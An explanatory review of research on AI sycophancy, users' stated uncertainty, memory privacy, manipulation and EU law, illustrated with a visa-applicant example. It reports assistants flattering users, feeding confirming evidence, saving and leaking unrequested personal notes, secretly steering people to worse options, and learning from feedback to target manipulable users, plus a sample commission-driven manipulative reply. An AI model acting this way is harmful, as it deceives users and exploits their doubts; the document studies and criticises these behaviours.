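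Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating by asking a model for the same probability three times: with no opinion attached, with a named stranger's opinion, and with the user's. Suppose a model puts March at 50% on the evidence alone, at 60% after "Alex believes it was March" and at 75% after "I believe it was March". In log-odds, these are 0, 0.41 and 1.10. The first 0.41 is what the model takes anyone's opinion to be worth, and the other 0.69 counts as sycophancy:

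sycophantic shift = log-odds after the user's opinion − log-odds after a stranger's opinion

All six untrained models in the main comparison shifted significantly, but the size of the shift varied greatly. The average shift was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, enough to move a model from 50% to 52%. For Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, it was 1.16, enough to move it from 50% to 76%.

The comparison assumes that the user knows no more than a stranger. That is fair for the paper's tasks, such as predicting how other people's conversations will end, but the visa user may have a letter from the consulate. A remedy can also reduce one shift while increasing another. Training Llama 3.2 1B to update more consistently cut the sycophantic shift to 0.12 but raised the shift after a stranger's opinion from about zero to 0.66, because the model had mostly learned to treat everyone's opinion alike.

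*BASIL* also measures whether the user's opinion makes the model less consistent with its own stated probabilities. Suppose Bayes' rule, applied to those probabilities, gives 60%. If the model raises its answer by 10 points to agree with the user, its error grows if it started at 70%, but happens to disappear if it started at 50%. The experiments mostly found this pattern. But the 60% target is calculated without the user's opinion, so this measure can count a justified response to the user as an error.

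### Stated confidence and the model's own uncertainty

A wrong suggestion from a user who is only "20% sure" should lower a model's accuracy very little if the model weighs the user's confidence properly. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024) tested this with simulated users. When the task was to forecast how conversations would end, a wrong suggestion lowered the accuracy of Qwen2 72B by 20 points if the user was "80% sure" and by 17 points if the user was "20% sure". Two smaller models lost between 42 and 49 points at either level. These models are old now, but the result is a reason to check that an assistant uses the confidence a user states and doesn't just acknowledge it.

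The user's confidence can also help predict whether the model's answer is right. The usual method converts a raw confidence signal Z, such as the probability the model assigned to its own words, into a probability P of being right. Sicilia and colleagues add terms that depend on what the user said:

log-odds of P = αZ + β + γ₁ + γ₂Z

The values of γ₁ and γ₂ depend on whether the user made no suggestion, made one without saying how sure they were, or made one and said they were 20% or 80% sure. With calibrated users, whose "80% sure" suggestions were right 80% of the time, this method explained 5.0% of the variation in whether the model was right, while the usual method explained none. With users who were right half the time however sure they said they were, it explained 0.2%, so this method too requires a record of the user's accuracy.

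### What agreement does to users

An assistant can also affect how confident its user is. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. The rule was that all three numbers were even, and everyone first saw 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed them another set that fitted the rule. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which rules it out.

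| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| At random from sets that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

People who used the ordinary chatbot became more confident, although about 94% of them were wrong. Every example it showed could be true, so checking its facts would not have revealed the problem. Random examples worked five times as well, but they also destroyed most people's confidence. More of the people who saw them left before giving a final rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% of those whose examples fitted their guess), perhaps because honest evidence can be unpleasant to receive. The task was abstract, and participants had no reason to care about the rule.

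Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even perfectly rational people would be misled if they didn't know how the chatbot chose its examples. Suppose 100 users each think there is a 60% chance that the answer is March and a 40% chance that it is April. If what they say follows those odds, about 60 will tell the chatbot March and about 40 will say April. If the chatbot then gives each user evidence that fits what they said, about 60 will become nearly certain of March and about 40 nearly certain of April, even though the group's average credence in March stays at 60%.

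Batista and Griffiths report that Rathje and colleagues also found people's attitudes became more extreme and more certain after short conversations with a sycophantic AI. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) describes these conversations as political. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies about personal conflicts left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. People in both studies tended to prefer the sycophantic AI, and those in the second also rated it as less biased, so users' impressions are a poor guide to whether an assistant is flattering them.

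Naveed and Fain's own results, from November 2026, are less clear. They had 200 people talk with one of four versions of GPT-5.4 mini about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. One version put accuracy above agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. Participants rated their confidence before and after each discussion.

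Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ significantly between versions. Confidence fell after 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one, or about 21 discussions and 5 if the groups were equal in size. However, it also fell after 9.7% of discussions with the most sycophantic version, which is hard to explain if agreement alone keeps people confident. The ordinary version was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views at least 71.7% of the time in separate tests, so the comparison may have been too weak to show a difference. The study had no group that thought about the questions alone, so it can't show how much of the rise came from talking to an AI.

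Participants rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary one for respect, satisfaction and trust. A second study of feedback on emails found no significant difference in the quality of the final drafts. The researchers can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the assistant expressed it.

### Breaking the loop

An assistant that asks how sure the user is before it replies should keep that rating when it records a later one. Two studies, by Batista and Griffiths and by Naveed and Fain, took ratings at both points, which shows that this method works for measuring influence. They used the ratings only for analysis, so they did not test whether an assistant gives better advice when it has the earlier rating.

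The assistant should also not count its own influence as new evidence. In the opening example, the assistant's replies raise the user's confidence from 60% to 88%. The 88% helps predict how much a correction will surprise the user, but only the original 60% is evidence about when the rule changed. If the user comes back more confident after a week, the assistant can ask what they have read since. If they have read the consulate's notice, the assistant should check the notice and count it once. It can also help the user avoid double counting by saying, "I'm only going by the forum post you mentioned." None of the experiments above tested an assistant that follows this rule.

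Researchers have tested several ways for a model to form an answer without relying on the user's view. Dubois and colleagues had one model turn the user's statement into a question and a second model answer only the question. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Having a single model do both steps was less effective, but still worked better than the instruction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary of the study, suggests that users can get some of the benefit by asking "Is X true?" instead of stating what they believe. The tests used single messages on debatable topics, so they don't show whether the method makes factual answers more accurate.

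Bhalla and Gligorić instead had models consider what they would answer if the user had said the opposite or given no view. Most models' scores fell close to zero when they had ten worked examples to follow. The plain instruction against sycophancy was unreliable and made one model worse. The researchers also checked that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence when using the method, an important test given what Shapira and colleagues found.

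A model can also consult a copy of itself that isn't told which view is the user's. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this on two models, using disputes in which the user described "my side" and "their side". The copy saw "Person D" and "Person Q" instead. After seeing the copy's verdict, the models followed it in 85% and 79% of cases. Sycophancy shrank but remained significant, because the models sometimes overrode the verdict in the user's favour. Christian and Mazor take this as a sign that some of the sycophancy was intentional. A designer could prevent such overrides by requiring the model to name the evidence that changed its answer.

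On their own, the models rarely consulted a copy, and when they did, they often gave it too little information. The visa assistant would have to pass on the user's country and visa category but leave out "I think it was March". Once it had an answer, it could read the user's belief and the reason for it, and revise the answer if the reason was good. It would still need the user's hedge to decide how much to explain.

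The assistant should also look for evidence without using the user's guess. This is why random examples worked best in the number task, which is the most direct test of the idea with real people. Batista and Griffiths mention earlier research in which people searched for "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would have given more balanced results. For the visa user, the assistant should search for the date of the rule change and leave "March" out of the query.

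## Privacy and manipulation risks of knowing what a user doubts

Assistants can infer how sure users are from hedges, pauses and repeated questions, so users don't get to choose whether to disclose their doubts. For example, a user who gives an assistant their address for a visa application knows that it has the address. They may not know that it has also recorded "unsure about moving", because they never asked it to and may never have said so outright. The inference may also be wrong.

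An estimate of a user's uncertainty is also useful to anyone who wants to influence that user. In Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment, unsure people followed wrong advice about twice as often as confident people did. A list of what someone doubts may therefore show where they are easiest to sway.

### What assistants keep and what they show

The two large 2026 audits of what commercial assistants store about people show how easily an assistant could keep an estimate of how sure a user is without the user noticing. The audits did not measure whether assistants store such estimates.

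In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, along with 7,051 notes that ChatGPT had saved about 766 of these people. To find out whether users had asked for each note, they searched the message before it for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages, allowing for typos. Only 4.6% of the messages contained such a phrase, so ChatGPT had apparently saved the other 95% of the notes without being asked. Some users may have asked in other words, but probably not often enough to change the conclusion.

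The audit focused on health. A language model flagged health information in 21% of the conversations and 41% of the notes. The second figure is probably too high, because the model's main finding in 62% of those notes was background such as age or occupation. It also gave 82% of all notes the lowest risk score, which its instructions reserved for general remarks or text without personal health data. Zaman and Hoque argue that memory disproportionately keeps the riskiest details, but their figures don't support this, since the high-risk share was about 3.6% for both conversations and notes.

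The audit's examples are more worrying than its averages, because ChatGPT had turned questions about temporary symptoms into notes describing a lasting condition. It could do the same with doubt, recording one evening's question about moving abroad as "wants to leave the country". Kwon found that other memory products dropped hedges when they condensed a remark, which suggests this is likely. The audit covers ChatGPT's older memory system. OpenAI has since made a summary the default, and users now see individual notes only if they switch back.

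Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested in *FORGETMENOT* whether users can see and delete what assistants store. They invented two people with 83 attributes each, such as blood type and favourite food, and had them chat with the free versions of five assistants in June and July 2026. They chose unusual values so that the assistants would be less likely to guess them. After deleting the chats but not the saved memories, they compared each assistant's visible memory list with its answers to direct questions about every attribute. In a separate test, they deleted both chats and memories, waited 48 hours and asked again.

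| Assistant | Attributes in the visible list | Attributes recovered by direct questions | Answers that disclosed an attribute after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 71% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 39% | 48% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 0% | 35% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 25% | 25% | 2.1% |

The first two columns of figures come from conversations in which nobody asked the assistant to remember anything. On average, direct questions recovered 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the visible lists contained, so a user whose doubts aren't in the list can't conclude that the assistant has no record of them. The last column averages over several kinds of question, some designed to trick the assistant. An assistant could guess a relationship status correctly after deletion, but it is much less likely to guess a history of ulcerative colitis, which ChatGPT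 also disclosed.

Stored information can also leave the conversation. When Jarin and colleagues gave Gemini access to email and prompted it to use stored details, it disclosed the attribute in question to an outside recipient 31.9% of the time. An assistant with a note about the visa user's plans could similarly reveal, in an email to the user's manager, that the user was thinking of emigrating.

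The 83 attributes included psychological traits such as emotional stability, but not how sure the person was of any belief. Researchers could fill this gap by having invented users hedge some claims and state others flatly. They could then ask the assistant in a new conversation which claims the user had doubted.

### Which inferences people accept

People are often more curious than upset when they see what an AI can infer about them. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a program that drew inferences from 18 Americans' ChatGPT histories, and asked the participants to rate 215 of these inferences. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.7 for inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising, and 4.8 for those they found neither. The participants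 were mostly young and knew AI well, so other users may react differently.

An accurate inference could still be unwelcome. Participants saw no use in the system knowing 14% of the inferences they rated as accurate. One accepted a description of her planning habits but could not see "why it would want to know that". The estimate that the visa user is unsure of March has a clear use, because it changes what the assistant should explain. A general label such as "indecisive" would be much harder to justify.

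Comfort also varied with who would use the inference and for what purpose. It averaged 3.75 for the AI company improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools acting on the user's behalf. Each question paired one recipient with one purpose, so we can't tell from the study which mattered more. One participant found visible advertising less intrusive than an assistant changing how it talked to them. An assistant that adjusts its explanations to the user's confidence does this, so even a helpful use of the estimate may bother some people.

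In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users about assistants' memory in general. Some believed that an assistant's memory lasted only for one conversation. The users' concerns included profiling and unwanted persuasion, and they wanted control over what the system had inferred as well as what they had told it.

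In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents in which people told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten. They sorted the information into 15 categories, including emotional vulnerability and negative self-image. Doubt has no category of its own, but people may still not want an AI to remember it. The survey asked what people had disclosed, so it would have missed inferences they didn't know about. The researchers also note that someone may be content for an AI to know they work in tech, but not that they are looking for another job. The visa user's doubt about moving could reveal much the same thing.

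### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to delete the estimate when the conversation ends. This loses almost nothing in the case of the rule change's date, because the estimate is obsolete once the user has read the notice. Deleting the estimate about the move is a bigger loss, because the assistant would have to ask about the user's plans each time and couldn't notice that they had changed their mind three times.

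Current products make it hard for users to choose what an assistant forgets. Xu and colleagues point out that users have to choose a temporary chat before they start, but may realise only afterwards that they said too much. Switching memory off loses the useful notes too, and deleting single notes requires finding them first. Xu and colleagues propose FENCE, which lets users choose categories in advance and keeps any conversation in those categories out of memory. In a test, 15 participants found it more usable and trustworthy than deleting notes afterwards, though they tried it only briefly and with fictional scenarios.

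A designer could add "doubts and undecided plans" to the categories. But FENCE excludes whole conversations, so the visa user's nationality and visa category would also be left out of memory, and the user would have to type both again. The filter would also have to detect the doubt in order to keep it out of memory, and the user would be relying on the company to discard that result.

Showing users the estimate lets them object to it. Monteiro and colleagues displayed the messages behind each inference, which helped participants trace mistakes. For the visa user, the assistant could say, "I took 'I think' to mean that you weren't sure about March," which describes its reading of one message without judging the person as "you lack confidence about visas" would. Even a well-worded display has risks. In *Who Should I Trust*, some people became less confident after seeing a low estimate of their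 ability. Anyone who shares the user's device could also read the note about the move. Putting the display behind a button reduces both risks, but fewer users will find it.

Letting users correct the assistant's estimate of their doubt makes it more accurate and fairer. Someone who always writes "I think" can explain the habit, and the assistant can stop treating the phrase as doubt. Making corrections takes effort, and some users will claim to be surer than they are. The assistant should record what the user says about their own mind and still tell them that the notice gives May. The correction also has to reach copies of the old estimate and conclusions drawn from it, which may be difficult if assistants can't reliably delete even a plain fact.

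The company can also limit what it uses the estimate for. In *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026) accept that personalisation needs inferences. They consider an inference a privacy problem when it is sensitive and goes beyond what the task needs or the user would expect, particularly if the system keeps it, reuses it elsewhere or uses it against the user. By this standard, the assistant may use the doubt about March to decide whether to quote the notice, but it shouldn't tell an advertiser or a travel-booking tool that the user is unsure about moving.

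Users can't check whether a company respects such a limit. Salha-Galvan and Xu therefore want auditors to examine which components of a system receive personal information, as well as what the system tells the user. They also want audits to weigh privacy against usefulness, since an assistant could protect the user's doubts perfectly by ignoring them. Asking permission for every new use would give users more control, but Monteiro and colleagues warn that so many requests could burden them.

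An assistant's behaviour can reveal its estimate of a user's doubt even if the estimate never leaves the system. If the assistant answers every question about Lisbon with reassurance, someone reading over the user's shoulder may guess that the user is nervous about going. Adapting the amount of evidence to the user's doubt reveals less than adapting the tone.

### Informing an unsure person and exploiting their doubt

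Suppose the company behind the assistant earns a commission from a relocation agency that charges €400. The user has said that they aren't sure about March and don't know whether they want to move. The assistant could write:

"The official notice says May, not March. You can apply until 30 September and withdraw later, so you don't have to decide about moving yet."

Or it could write:

"Many people get these rules wrong, and a mistake could lose you the visa. Since you aren't sure, the safest thing is to book our partner agency today."

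Both replies depend on the same estimate. The first gives the user the date and leaves them free to think about the move. The second could make only true claims, but it leaves out the date because a user who knew it would have less reason to pay. It also presents their doubt about moving as a reason to hurry.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's rational agency. A designer can apply this definition to a reply by asking whether the reply leaves the user better able to judge the matter, and whether it would still work if the user knew why the assistant had chosen it. Pressure alone doesn't make a reply manipulative. If a deadline really is tomorrow, telling the user to act today gives them useful information.

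Users can't be relied on to notice the difference, and those who doubt themselves may be the least likely to object. *The Siren Song of LLMs*, a 2025 study of how people respond to manipulative chatbot designs, describes participants who let suspicious behaviour pass because they distrusted their own judgement or assumed the AI would not mislead them. One, who knew very little about AI, said they would believe a chatbot that told them they were in the top 1–2% of people. The study describes only a few such cases, and these participants' doubts concerned AI, not the subject of the conversation.

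The second reply claims expertise and appeals to fear. In *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), authority and emotional framing had the strongest effects on people's behavior, and some of the effect remained a week later. An assistant can use either technique without knowing anything about the user, so how much an estimate of the user's doubts would add is a separate question.

### Whether models persuade by working out what people think

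Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, using o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Theory of mind is the ability to understand others' behaviour in terms of what they know and want. They studied a demanding form of it, in which a persuader finds out what someone knows and wants and then plans what to tell them.

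In one persuasion game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the speed of AI development, its safety and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine of these effects, but the target is missing four. Two of the missing facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal, A, while the other two would lead them to choose B. The persuader has to reveal the first two and withhold the others.

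In the "revealed" version, the persuader sees what the target knows and values. In the "hidden" version, the persuader has to ask or guess. Telling the target everything always fails, and revealing facts at random rarely works. If the persuader picks a fact at random n times, possibly repeating some, the chance of success is

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of never revealing either of the two harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then revealing both helpful facts. The result is highest at n = 6, where it is only 7.5%.

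In the first experiment, the target was a simple program called the "rational bot". It answered truthfully when asked what it knew or valued but never volunteered anything, and only relevant facts could change its choice. In the second, people played the target, using values the researchers had assigned. In the third, people chose according to their own values, and the revealed version showed the persuader the target's answers to a short survey. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

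| Target | Persuader | Target's knowledge and values hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

o3 did no better than chance against the bot when it had to find out what the bot knew and wanted. It asked fewer questions per game than human persuaders did (4.7 compared with 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 compared with 2.5), which made it more likely to mention one that helped B. When it could see the bot's knowledge and values, it succeeded far more often than people did, so its difficulty was apparently in getting the information rather than using it. Moore and colleagues caution that the failure could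 also reflect weak planning, or trouble with a partner as uncooperative as the bot.

With human targets, o3 succeeded about half the time in the hidden version of the second experiment, although it asked only 0.4 questions per game on average. The researchers calculated that the same conversations would have persuaded the bot just 2% of the time. People volunteer what they want to know, and rhetoric can sway them. They would also pick the persuader's proposal when two options looked equally good, whereas the bot always kept its first choice. So the higher success rate doesn't prove people were gullible, and their choices were never worse for them than the bot's would have been.

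These results weaken the argument that an assistant becomes dangerous once it can model its user's mind. O3 persuaded people while showing little sign of modeling their minds. Hiding a user's doubts from a persuasive assistant would not make it harmless, so a privacy rule can't replace a rule against manipulation.

But a stored user model gives an assistant the information o3 failed to get by asking. An assistant with the note "unsure about moving, worried about money" is in the same position as a persuader in the revealed version. When people had their own values, o3's success rose from 43% to 94% (about 10 of 23 games to 17 of 18) once it could see their survey answers. These samples are small, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers included games they had originally excluded. In the second experiment, the rise from 51% to 66% was not significant either. The persuaders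 saw what targets knew and valued, not how sure they were, so nobody has yet measured what an estimate of doubt would add.

Other evidence on whether personal information makes persuasion more effective is mixed. According to the review in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, GPT-4 was more persuasive in debates when it had personal details about its opponent, and personalised messages worked better than generic ones, but tailoring political messages to their audience added little.

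Newer systems may also be better at finding out what people think. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) describes a method in which persuasive agents infer a user's beliefs, desires and intentions step by step. Someone should repeat the rational-bot test with current models before a designer relies on o3's weakness as a safeguard.

### Advertising and training for approval

Companies have the means and a motive to target people because they are unsure, though none of these studies shows a company doing so. Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has introduced advertisements based on what people discuss with ChatGPT. An advertiser gains little from reaching someone who has already decided, so a record of who is undecided could be valuable. Some participants in the study feared that advertisers would exploit inferences about their health worries or other vulnerabilities.

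AI advisers with a hidden aim can strongly influence people's choices. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* describes a 2026 experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers secretly tried to steer people towards an inferior option. The odds of choosing it rose five- to eightfold. If 20% of people would have chosen it anyway, that increase would bring the share to between 56% and 67%. People still rated the advisers as helpful, so customer satisfaction surveys would not uncover this kind of steering.

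A model can also learn to exploit doubt without anyone intending it. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* reports that Williams and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on user feedback learned to target the users most open to manipulation. Those users were simulated, so the experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so in products. The visa user could be affected in the same way. If undecided people give better ratings to replies that tell them what to do, training on those ratings will teach a model to recognise indecision and respond with false certainty.

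Counting manipulative phrases is not enough to detect the problem. The same review describes a study of 10,101 people in which a model's tendency to use manipulation did not reliably predict how well the manipulation worked. A better test would be for a company to give the assistant its estimate of users' doubts in half of conversations, withhold it in the rest, and compare what users do. If undecided users bought more from sponsors when the assistant had the estimate, but later regretted more of their purchases, the estimate would be helping the company at their expense.

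### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. Three of its bans bear on user uncertainty.

The first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act covers techniques that aim at this effect and those that have it without the provider intending it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy.

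The reply that pushes the relocation agency might well count as manipulative, but losing €400 may not be significant harm. Persuading the user to give up their job and flat on false grounds is a stronger case. EU consumer law also bans misleading and aggressive sales practices, without requiring significant harm, so it may cover cases the AI Act doesn't.

The second ban covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Under the guidelines, a temporary situation such as unemployment, heavy debt or migration status can qualify, but loneliness can't, because anyone may experience it. By the same reasoning, ordinary doubt about a date wouldn't qualify. The visa user might still be protected because of their migration status, but a citizen with the same doubts about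 changing jobs would have to rely on the ban on manipulation.

The third bans inferring people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, and the guidelines limit the ban to inferences from such data. Pitch and hesitation in speech are biometric, as is typing rhythm, but the words of a message are not. An assistant that treated long pauses between keystrokes as a sign of doubt would therefore not be exempt just because its users type.

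It is unclear whether uncertainty counts as an emotion. The Act's eleven examples of emotions include surprise, embarrassment and satisfaction, but not doubt or confidence. But the list is not exhaustive, and the guidelines call for a broad reading. They treat inferring students' interest and attention as prohibited, although these are arguably no more emotional than doubt. A university in the EU would therefore take a legal risk if it used a voice-based tutor like ITSPOKE to detect uncertainty. It could avoid most of that risk by having the tutor ask students how sure they are, or use only a transcript of what they say.

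Outside work and education, the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk and requires anyone who deploys it to inform the people it is used on. If uncertainty counts as an emotion, these rules would cover the visa user's voice assistant at home.

### How data protection law treats inferences

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. An assistant's note that a named user seems unsure about something is a similar assessment. The company running the assistant therefore needs a legal basis for keeping the note, must limit its use to stated purposes and may keep no more than those purposes require. The user can generally ask to see the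 note and have it corrected or, in many circumstances, erased.

The GDPR sets stricter rules for using data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, and in 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled that these rules also cover data that reveal such things indirectly. An assistant's note that a user is unsure about leaving their church or having an operation could therefore fall under them, even if the assistant inferred the doubt from a few hesitant questions.

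These rights are easier to apply to facts than to estimates. A user can prove that a stored birth date is wrong, but not that they felt sure when they wrote "I think". Users' right to transfer their data to another service covers only data they provided, and European regulators read this as excluding inferences. The law is even harder to apply to an estimate that exists only in a network's activity while it writes a reply, because the company has no record to show or correct.

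California's privacy law is more explicit, defining personal information to include inferences that a business uses to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends or attitudes. An estimate of how sure the visa user is about moving would probably count if it were part of such a profile.

Jarin and colleagues recommend that regulators apply existing rights of access and deletion to assistants' long-term memory, and require companies to disclose all the information about a user that can influence later replies. The company would then have to include the note about the move in the visa user's copy of their data, even if the assistant's memory screen didn't show it. If the user asked the company to delete the note, the assistant would also have to stop acting on it.
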